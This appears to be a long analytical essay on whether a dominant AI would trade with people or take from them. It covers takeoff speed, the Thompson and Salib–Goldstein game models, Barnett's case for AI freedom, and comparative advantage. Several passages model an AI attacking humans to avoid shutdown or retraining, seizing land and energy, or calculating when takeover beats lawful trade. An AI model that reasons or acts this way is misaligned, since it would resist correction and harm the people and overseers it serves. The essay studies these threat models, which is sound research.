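Hanson did not think Yudkowsky had shown that AI would make such a jump. He understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that one AI might grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. That means doubling every three hours or so, far faster than most AI researchers or economists expected. Yudkowsky replied that it would probably take years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would survive a takeoff lasting two years. Sixty doublings in two years means one every 12 days. The leader would then be only 1.5 times the size of a rival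 one week behind, but about 33,000 times the size of a rival six months behind.

A slower takeoff also gives others time to react. Hanson pointed out that if they noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. The American atomic bomb project, which came up elsewhere in the debate, supports both points. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, noted that it kept its secrets from Germany better than from the Soviet Union, because many of the scientists sympathised with communism.

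### AIs that trade only with one another

Even if no AI outgrows the others, people could fall behind all of them. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in a comment under his own essay. Several AI projects might advance at the same pace, trade improvements, and reach a compromise among themselves, then use up the living world together without caring about people. The catch-up claim would be true in this case, since every leading AI would have rivals close behind. The AIs might also depend on one another as much as today's companies do, but they would not need anything from people.

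People can't use most of what the AIs would trade. An AI can sell a better way of reasoning to another AI that knows how to install it, but the human brain wasn't designed to accept upgrades. Yudkowsky compared people to "a country that no one can invest in" and that can't adopt new technology. Despite Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage, he also thought the AIs could lose more by instructing and checking slow, unreliable workers than they gained from the work.

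Hanson replied, as he later did about retirees, that AIs that robbed people would weaken the institutions that protect the AIs from one another. He expected the AIs to enforce at least limited rights, such as ownership of land or sunlight, so that even unproductive people would receive a tiny share of an enormous income. He accepted that rights which gave most income to a few would not survive. The protection is therefore strongest when the AIs give up little by respecting what people own.

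Shulman doubted Hanson's argument on historical grounds, writing that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. Such cases show that governments can strip one group of its rights without abolishing law for everyone else. The rest of the society may still have been harmed, however, so the cases don't refute all of Hanson's argument. The AIs might also find it easier than people do to agree on whom to exclude. Yudkowsky expected them to watch all their dealings at once and inspect one another's code, which would make promises easier to check.

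Shulman also argued that a group with the first emulations could copy a few trusted experts, replacing thousands of hired researchers with millions who began with the same aims. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and political movements split. Shulman replied that the group could keep testing the copies and restore them from earlier versions if their values changed. He added that people who hoped to live off the emulations' work would need this kind of control too, because many emulations would face deletion when newer ones took their jobs. If the owners could make millions of copies accept deletion, they could probably also make them conquer the world.

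### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow AI researcher, restated the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shortly before the book came out, Albergotti (2025) interviewed Yudkowsky for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Staff at MIRI, a research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, helped Yudkowsky and Soares assemble online answers to common questions.

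One of these, MIRI's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, considers whether people might survive AI as horses survived new technology. A few horses stayed useful, and people kept others out of love. By analogy, people would survive only if they remained useful to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or if it cared about them in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would not remain useful, because the AI could get more from the matter and energy in human bodies by rearranging them into something more efficient. They write that as technology advances, the AI "won't just be stuck relying on humans".

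This version of the argument no longer requires one AI to get ahead of its rivals, since a group of AIs could make the same calculation. It is also more convincing about the distant future than about the years before it. A superintelligence that might eventually find better uses for everything people own could still need chip engineers and power-station workers for a decade. How much control people keep during that decade depends on how hard those workers are to replace and whether they are willing to strike.

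AI forecasters can now describe a self-sufficient actor without relying on nanotechnology. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems combined with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that need no human work, mental or physical, to keep growing in number. If a plague killed everyone, such systems would repair their equipment, run their power plants and mine more materials.

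An economy of mines and robots would probably grow much more slowly than one of nanofactories. If it doubled every year, an actor with a six-month lead would have an economy only 41 percent larger than that of a rival with the same kind of machinery, and the rival might well be able to defend itself. People without such machinery would be in a much weaker position, because refusing to work or trade would no longer stop either actor.

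## The case that a dominant actor would still rather trade than take

An actor that people can no longer stop by refusing to work might still choose to trade with them, because they can be worth more to it alive and working than anything it could seize from them. Two recent models are attempts to identify when this claim would hold for an AI whose goals conflict with people's. The AI commentator Matthew Barnett has argued for the claim less formally.

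### Buying zinc or stealing it

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson works through four situations, each harder for people than the last.

In the mildest case, people can punish theft, for example with fines or by cutting the AI's electricity, computing power or internet access. The AI gains *S* from a theft that goes unpunished and *E* from a purchase, and it loses *P* if people punish it, with *S* > *E* > −*P*. It will buy the zinc if it expects punishment. But people will punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than letting it go. An AI that steals $1 million worth of zinc will get away with it if punishment would cost $5 million. Thompson compares this to the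 way societies tolerate some crime. The AI could keep every theft small enough to go unpunished, though people might punish small thefts at a loss to deter later ones.

Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other territories and people can move some of their production there. Paying for zinc is then never the AI's best choice. It can steal everything, which brings *S* this year but only a smaller amount *s* in each later year, because producers have left. Or it can skim, taking *T* every year and leaving people enough to make them stay. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*. Write *δ* for the AI's discount factor, the value it puts today on one unit that it will receive next year. Skimming is at least as good as stealing when

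*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI skims as long as it values next year's zinc at least two thirds as much as this year's. If it could skim only 15 without driving people away, the threshold would rise to about 0.94. The threat to leave works only because the model assumes that a rival would take less.

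In the next situation, one AI rules everyone, or several collude, so people have nowhere else to go. The same condition applies, but here *s* is low because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. The economist Mancur Olson described rulers with an "encompassing interest" in their subjects' output, who take a share each year because ruining their subjects would destroy their revenue. Thompson expects a dominant AI to tax people in this way because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. It might commit itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to invest.

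The AI pays for nothing in either of these two situations, so they are far from trade. Thompson accepts that the same logic fits slavery. A patient owner would feed and educate its human workers, and treat their illnesses, if that raised their output over time.

In the last situation the AI has only one chance to take anything, so the prospect of future taxes cannot restrain it. People move first, and because they know that the AI would steal any surplus, they make only enough zinc for themselves. The AI can take that small amount, ignore people and do something else, or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. If ignoring them is worth *I*, and *β* is the AI's discount factor for the wait until delivery, the AI pays in advance when *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. With *I* at 40 and *E* at 50, *β* must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on how producers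 in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

| Situation | Outcome if the condition holds | Outcome if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | The AI buys, if punishing costs people less than the theft | The AI steals |
| People can flee to rival AIs | The AI skims, if it is patient | The AI steals everything once, and people leave |
| One AI rules everyone | The AI taxes, if it is patient | The AI keeps taking all it can, and people produce less |
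| The AI has no long-term stake | The AI pays in advance, if it will wait for delivery | The AI ignores people, who live at subsistence |

The result that the AI would pay in advance is the most surprising and probably the most fragile. An AI that can wait for delivery could also threaten people and wait for them to work, which the model doesn't allow in this situation. The model also assumes that people lose nothing by making the zinc. If they would lose more by doing the work than the AI could take from them in revenge, they would keep the advance and make nothing, and an AI that expected this would not pay. People can also withhold only what they have yet to make, and the ore, land and power stations already exist.

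### When patience does not protect people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is too impatient to care about their future output. But an AI far stronger than every government and every other AI would meet the first two conditions together. People would then be protected only if the AI were patient enough to care about what they would produce later.

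The AI's patience depends partly on how it could use what it seizes. If seized factories and power stations let it double its resources every year, a unit of zinc today is worth two next year, and *δ* is only 0.5 however long the AI expects to exist. That is below the two-thirds threshold in the example, so the AI would steal. Fast growth therefore weakens the preference claim, and it also makes a lead more valuable.

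Patience could even make the AI more likely to remove people. The model assumes that the AI's income falls after it ruins them. Suppose instead that people pay 40 a year in tax, but the AI could earn 60 a year by using their land, ore and electricity itself. Removing them would cost 200 once and bring in an extra 20 every year from the following year on. This is worthwhile if 20*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is more than 200, which means a *δ* above about 0.91. Only a very patient AI would then remove the people, which is the reverse of Thompson's result.

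The argument therefore depends on people's output being worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Thompson argues in a footnote that the AI has better uses for its computing power than making zinc, so it gains by leaving such work to people. Whether human labour would keep its value in this way depends on comparative advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption outright.

Thompson also considers an AI that supplies itself and has no reason to steal, but causes pollution or other harm as it pursues its goals. People might pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But if the AI needs nothing from them, they have nothing to pay it with, however willing they are.

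### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a situation in which humans and AIs can each attack the other. To protect humans, they propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The argument does not require AIs to be conscious.

Under present law an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to replace an AI whose goals differ from its own, and an AI cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off. Salib and Goldstein therefore model the conflict as a game in which each side can either attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first and people's second.

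| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and people are in a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. The threat of legal penalties doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

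Salib and Goldstein test a simpler remedy, a legal right not to be deleted. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better, which would give it part of the 5,000 they get by attacking an AI that does not fight back. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to ignore the AI, which would then attack. A split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people meets both conditions, but if the total were 3,999, no split would work. Since every unit the AI gains comes from people's share, it also has reason to expect them to take the right away later.

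Another possibility is a contract in which both sides promise not to attack, but no one could enforce it, however large the penalty. In ordinary business, a court can make a party pay for breaking a contract because the court still exists after the breach. An AI that broke a promise not to overthrow humanity would destroy the court, the police who collect damages, and perhaps everyone who could have sued. If people broke the promise instead, the AI would no longer exist to bring a claim.

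### Many small trades

Courts can enforce small contracts because the courts still exist after a breach. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if it doesn't get the time. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3 for a completed trade, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once, while the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought.

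This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. With a discount factor of *δ* per round, trading for ever is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994.

| Discount factor per round | Value of trading for ever | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
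| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, writing that it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. That is true when the discount factor is above 0.9994, but below that no number of rounds is enough.

The threshold is harder to meet when the two sides trade less often. With one round a day, the AI could value next year's gains at only about 80 percent of this year's and still prefer trade. With one round a year, it would have to value them at more than 99.94 percent. The discount factor also has to include the risk that trade will end. A 0.1 percent chance in each round that people shut the AI down would make attack the better choice, even for an AI with unlimited patience. The payoffs are only illustrative. If each trade brought 30, the threshold would fall to 0.994.

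An AI that has completed 1,667 trades still has the 5,001 it earned, and attacking would add to it. At every point, the gain from attacking must therefore be weighed against only the value of the trade still to come. The article's appendix avoids this problem by fixing the attacker's total, whatever it earned before. In its three-round example, each trade brings 4 and an attacker ends with 10 in total, so partners who trade throughout finish ahead with 12. If an attacker kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would leave it with 18. Its partner could foresee this and attack earlier, and trade would unravel from the last round back to the first.

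Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires a game with no fixed last round. This may be realistic for two companies that expect to stay in business, but it is less realistic for an AI that expects its own robots to replace human workers in ten years, because it can already estimate when trade will stop being useful.

### What each side expects of the other

Even if trade is worth far more than 5,000 to both sides, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. An AI that is sure people will attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that their game has become a "stag hunt", in which cooperation is best for everyone but safe only for someone who expects the others to cooperate.

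The payoffs show how much suspicion the peace could survive. Write *V* for the long-run value of trade and *q* for the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is better when

(1 − *q*)*V* > 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be below (*V* − 5,000)/(*V* − 4,000). If *V* is 5,001, as it is after 1,667 undiscounted rounds, a suspicion of just 0.1 percent is enough to make attack the better choice. At 6,000 the two sides can tolerate a 50 percent chance of attack, and at 10,000 about 83 percent. So trade that is only slightly more valuable than conquest gives almost no security, while very valuable trade can survive a good deal of distrust.

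Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade would be large enough to make cooperation the rational choice, but they also want the law to influence expectations. They suggest granting AIs rights before any are dangerous. People could exploit weak AIs and keep the gains for themselves, so sharing the gains would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

Such a signal would have to cover everyone who could attack. The model treats humanity as one player, although Salib and Goldstein note that a company that shuts down an AI gets the benefit while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. If 20 companies and governments could each destroy the AI, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be 64 percent. An AI might therefore decide to strike even if it trusted most of them.

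Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha as evidence that commerce reduces conflict. Jha found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. Jha and Moses Shayo also ran a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is strong evidence that a financial stake can change people's political choices. But neither study was about a party that could easily remove the other and do without it afterwards.

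A footnote in the same article describes a case that points the other way. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal, so the country lost trade. But the Inquisition kept the property, while others bore much of the loss. A powerful body can destroy trade that is valuable to its country if it doesn't depend on that trade itself. A single AI that owned everything would bear the whole loss, but an AI company or a military project inside a large state might not.

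### Getting rich within the law

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar proposal. He expects AIs that can plan and act independently to arrive soon, and thinks some may want autonomy that their developers did not intend to give them. "AI control" researchers try to prevent such AIs from becoming independent. Barnett warns that this could escalate the conflict, and argues that legal freedom would let AIs pursue their goals openly, with less reason to deceive anyone.

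The argument is that a very capable AI would do better to earn wealth lawfully than to seize it. An AI that wants paperclips can take a job and buy them with its wages, which will be extremely high if it is extremely capable. A takeover might fail, any ally the AI recruits might expose the plot, and fighting would destroy things the AI wants. People who share this view also extend Hanson's point about retirees to AIs, since today's AIs will become obsolete in their turn when better ones arrive.

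Whether this reasoning would persuade an AI depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed and how much the AI could get by lawful means. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to it, a failed one nothing, and a lawful career 60. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. If the lawful career is worth only 5, a 6 percent chance is enough. If a takeover is almost certain to work, the AI will refrain only if it can get nearly everything it wants lawfully.

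Defenders of the argument also point out that people have different values too, yet hardly anyone tries to conquer the world. This is a fair reply to the idea that any difference in goals leads to violence. But no person or group has ever had a good chance of defeating everyone else, so we would expect few attempts whether people prefer peace or just know they would lose.

AIs might also become dominant lawfully, if they earn and save so much more than people do that they eventually own almost everything. Salib and Goldstein consider a related danger, that a moderately powerful AI might use its new rights to become so strong that it no longer needs peace. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. The penalty would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had harmed no one yet. These rules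 could work while the courts were stronger than the AI. If the AI became stronger than the courts, people would face the kind of shift in power that can itself cause wars.

### How strong an AI the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AIs, meaning roughly human level with a wide margin on either side. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights. They write that "We are dead either way" if AIs can reliably overpower humanity, so giving those systems rights would make no difference.

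They do think an AI would have to be extremely strong to reach that point, because it would need to win with almost no losses, before people could destroy their own factories and crops to spite it. They suggest making conquest more harmful to the AI, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an attack. This would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. The system would not deter an AI that could quickly rebuild the chip factories or already had all the chips it needed.

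Below that level, peace can still leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than 40 percent. If the AI had a 99.9 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1 percent, it could expect about 99.8 percent from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave people more than 0.2 percent.

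At the world economy's present size, that share would come to less than $30 per person a year, far below subsistence. In an economy a hundred times larger, it would be nearly $3,000. Whether people could live on a settlement that both sides preferred to war would therefore depend on whether it came before or after enormous growth. If it came before, most people would starve unless their work was worth enough to the AI for it to pay them more than their bargaining position could secure.

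## Whether comparative advantage protects the weaker trading partner

People can live from trade with a far more capable actor only if what they sell is worth more than their living costs. Economists who expect people to meet this condition usually appeal to comparative advantage, which Ricardo explained in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) using the example of trade in cloth and wine.

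Ricardo supposed that one lot of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and that one lot of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at making both. Without trade, England needs 220 men to make one lot of each, and Portugal needs 170. If England makes two lots of cloth, Portugal makes two lots of wine, and they swap one lot for one, each ends up with the same goods, but England needs only 200 men and Portugal 160. Both gain because England gives up only five sixths of a lot of wine to make a lot of cloth, while Portugal would give up nine eighths.

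*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the theorem of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, alone | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

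Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but both countries save time by trading. Freedonia spends 8 hours making 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hot dogs, which it would have needed 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs instead of the 20 hours it would have needed to make the buns.

The price in this example is two buns per hot dog. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes and Sylvania gives up 1.5, so any price between those figures helps both. The price depends partly on the countries' sizes. A large enough country makes both goods itself and so fixes their relative price, as Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy in which AI can do all work. If Freedonia were huge and its firms competed for Sylvania's hot dogs, the price would be about 2.25 buns. Sylvania would then need only about 43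 hours, but Freedonia would need 26, the same as without trade. The weaker country therefore gets its best terms when the stronger one would lose almost nothing by ending the trade, so the prospect of that loss would do little to restrain the stronger country.

### What the theorem takes as given

The hot-dog arithmetic works only under certain conditions:

- Both parties go on existing. Sylvania's workers turn up next year whether or not their hot dogs earn enough to feed them.
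- Both keep their property and can refuse a deal. The theorem compares trading with living alone, and leaves out what the stronger party could get by force.
- They can deal with each other cheaply. Freedonia saves one hour, so if it spent two hours placing orders and checking hot dogs, it would do better to make its own.

Ricardo added another condition, that capital mostly stays at home. If English owners could move their capital to Portugal as easily as from London to Yorkshire, he wrote, they and the consumers of both countries would benefit from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. He thought fear for their property and attachment to their own country held them back. Few investors feel a similar attachment to human workers, and they can already choose between buying better tools for people and buying more machines. Workers can't follow capital into a data centre the way an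 English weaver could have followed the looms to Portugal.

### Work that does not pay for its keep

Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but it does not guarantee a wage high enough to keep the worker alive. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) adds that it does not predict how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

Horses are the standard example. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day with a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor could haul 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough each day can use the horse for one of them and the tractor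 for 10 more ton-miles of paid hauling. But if that extra hauling earns $1 a day and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer loses 50 cents a day by keeping the horse, even though its comparative advantage hasn't changed.

The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He notes that some wage would always have kept them all in work, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed". The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't save the horses, because they also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time.

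The same history partly supports the optimists. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for horses. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 to one within about three years, but horses were needed to carry its goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Demand for horses fell away only when engines could do nearly everything a horse could, and even then it fell slowly. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

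The long record of people finding new work after each invention is good evidence about machines that replace some kinds of work, but poor evidence about a machine that can replace all of them. People also have advantages that the horses replaced by engines lacked. Horses were property, while people own land, savings and shares, and most can vote.

### When the land is worth more than the worker

Yudkowsky's other objection is that a person's land may be worth more to a stronger party than anything the person could make on it. He gives the European settlement of the Americas as an example.

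Suppose a plot yields 10 units of food a year when a person works it and 1,000 when a machine does, ignoring the cost of running the machine. The person needs 8 units a year to live, so they have at most 2 to sell. A machine owner who leaves the person on the land for the sake of this trade gives up 1,000 units a year to get at most 2.

If property is secure, the person can live very well on rent. The machine's owner will pay any rent below 1,000, and the person will accept any rent above 10. At 500 a year, the person has more than sixty times what they need without working, however little they could have grown by hand.

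If property is not secure, the machine's owner can compare the rent with the cost of seizing the plot. Write *R* for the yearly rent, *K* for the one-off cost of seizure, and *δ* for the discount factor, as in Thompson's model of the AI that wants zinc. Seizing the plot is cheaper than leasing it when

*K* < *R*/(1 − *δ*)

A higher rent is better for the weaker party, but it gives the machine's owner more reason to seize the plot. If *δ* is 0.9, the owner would spend up to 5,000 to escape a rent of 500, and up to 1,000 to escape a rent of 100. If seizure costs 1,000, the person can therefore safely charge 100 a year, but not 500. If seizure costs less than 100, even a rent of 10 is unsafe, and the person would rather work the plot than accept less.

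The person's skills are the same in all these cases. Only *K* differs, and it depends on courts, police, allies and the person's own ability to resist. Enforced ownership therefore protects the person, while comparative advantage only helps determine how the two sides use what they own.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short post on the same forum, reaches this conclusion with an example about energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could use the person's 10,000 joules to make 500 videos. Seizing the energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the trade, so if it would lose only the trade by failing, it would try whenever its chance of success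 was above one in a thousand. According to the post, the AI will still trade if guarantees already protect the person.

Some people hope instead that a superintelligence would have so many resources that it would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers that Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it, nor would he pay $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere. This is a good answer to the argument from wealth alone. But an AI with so little to gain from Earth's sunlight would leave it alone if overcoming even slight resistance took more resources than the sunlight provided, so the danger depends on people being able to offer almost no resistance.

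### Scarce computing power

Supporters of comparative advantage can grant all this and still argue that an AI would want to hire people, which would at least give it a reason to keep them alive. In the best-known version of this argument, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI will become better than people at every task. But AI, unlike people, needs computing power, and the supply at any moment is limited, so whoever controls it has to choose what to use it for.

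In Noah Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering. So the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. If AI also made society enormously rich, Smith thinks people might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment with the human doctor.

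Salib and Goldstein apply this reasoning to an AI with goals of its own, because their case for trading with AIs depends on people having something to offer. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any technician, but chip time spent steering a repair robot is time it can't spend finding primes. Since there are infinitely many primes, it always has a better use for its chips. It might therefore give people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for looking after the server racks.

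They state two conditions for this: the AI must be short of something that human workers hardly use, and it must always have a valuable use for more of it. They also note that AIs and people could trade land or materials even if human labour were worthless, but only until the land and materials had changed hands.

Steve Newman's reply to Noah Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, argues that most jobs use something valuable besides labour. A delivery driver uses a van, and a surgeon works on a patient. If a human driver crashes more often, the van's owner may prefer an AI driver even when the human works for nothing. Explaining a task to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it. These drawbacks don't rule out every job, but they can turn a small gain from hiring a person into a loss.

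### If computing becomes cheap

Technologists often tell Noah Smith that he underestimates how cheap computing will become. He replies that his argument from comparative advantage holds however abundant computing becomes. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so society gives up more and more by taking AI away from its best use.

In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all work, nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If an AI needs 50 units of computing to do an hour of nursing, a hospital will pay a nurse at most $50 an hour when a unit rents for $1, and at most $5 when it rents for 10 cents. The value of a unit falls as computing grows, at least while computing is the scarce input, but it levels off above zero. Noah Smith is therefore right that human work keeps some value, but wages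 stop rising with the economy and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo also gives a reason to think workers as a group would not become poorer than they were before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they will work outside the zone only if they earn at least as much as they would inside it. This argument is strong as long as labour and computing are the only scarce inputs.

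Computing is scarce today. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so this capacity matches between 10,000 and a million brains. If it doubled every year, it would match the brains of all of the world's roughly eight billion people in 13 to 20 years. Software that needs less computing for each task would shorten this time.

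*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also argues that physical work may stay human for longer. Seeing, moving and handling objects feel easy to people but can take far more computing than mathematics. If these tasks require enough computing, people could keep such jobs for a long time, and labour would keep a share of income even as the economy grew. This would last for ever only if computing stopped growing or some physical tasks were impossible to automate. Salib and Goldstein expect the general human advantage in physical work to fade fairly soon because companies are investing heavily in robots and self-driving cars, though they think people could stay better at a few odd jobs for much longer.

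### If people and machines compete for land and energy

Cheap computing lowers wages, but competition for land and energy could remove any reason to hire people. Suppose an AI system can do a day's work with 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while feeding and housing a person for a day takes 20. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI gains by hiring the person and saving its chips. If energy is scarce, hiring the person wastes 15 kilowatt-hours a day. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

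Noah Smith accepts the danger too. He thinks horses disappeared mainly because they took up city land and people's time, and that AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He doubts this will happen, partly because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. That suggests something other than energy has limited the supply of chips. But the trend comes from a period when data centres weren't competing with households for a large part of the world's energy, so it is weak evidence about a time when they might be.

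Noah Smith's other reason is that governments would step in. In a 2026 repost of the essay, he says readers can treat it as an argument for limiting the energy and land that data centres use. Newman rightly objects that this replaces an economic argument with a political one. Noah Smith thinks a few AI owners with robot armies are unlikely to be able to overthrow governments, and his argument assumes that people own the AIs. He therefore assumes that no AI or AI owner has become dominant, so his essay supports the claim that humans would have jobs under a working government, not that trade prevents domination.

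Restrepo's guarantee about wages also weakens here, because a zone without AI would have to compete with everyone else for land and energy. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from labor, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". So the guarantee depends on people keeping what they own, as it did for the plot of land.

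But secure property doesn't protect people who own only their labour. Suppose a farmer next to the plot rents similar land for 1 a year, grows 10 and lives on the other 9. When machines arrive, their owners offer the landlord hundreds. The farmer loses the land and perhaps starves, although nobody has stolen anything. Noah Smith gives a real case that may be similar. A famine in India in the late 1800s killed millions, and growing crops for sale elsewhere probably made it worse. People without land or shares would need some other claim on the new wealth. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns.

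### Trading with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humanity often point out that people don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing to offer that people couldn't take. Katja Grace (2023) disputes this in *We don't trade with ants*, arguing that ants could clean the inside of pipes, deliver glue to small cracks or keep other insects off crops, and that people could not get this work by killing them.

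Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and guesses that they would work for $5 a day. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass in about three weeks, removing roughly 70 grams a day. Grace thinks this is more than the weight of crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so a colony might clean it for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. These figures are very rough, but they make it plausible that ants could do work worth at least the cost of feeding them.

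Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because people can't tell ants what they want or make them understand that they would get something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. People can understand and remember an offer, so an AI would not have this problem with them. It wouldn't need to share its most advanced ideas either, since even a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would let people strike a useful bargain with ants.

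Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that weakness alone makes a trading partner worthless, but it is less reassuring about how long people would stay useful. Ants can do many things that people can't, but Grace concedes that there may eventually be few or no things that people can do and AIs can't. Yudkowsky and Newman also point out that being able to talk with people doesn't mean that dealing with them takes little effort.

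Someone with no useful skills can still be paid to get out of the way. If people would spend $20 on poison to clear ants from a kitchen, they should be willing to pay the ants up to $20 to leave. An AI that wanted someone's land could likewise pay them to leave, but it would pay no more than the cost of removing them by force.

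## What the record of trade and war between states shows

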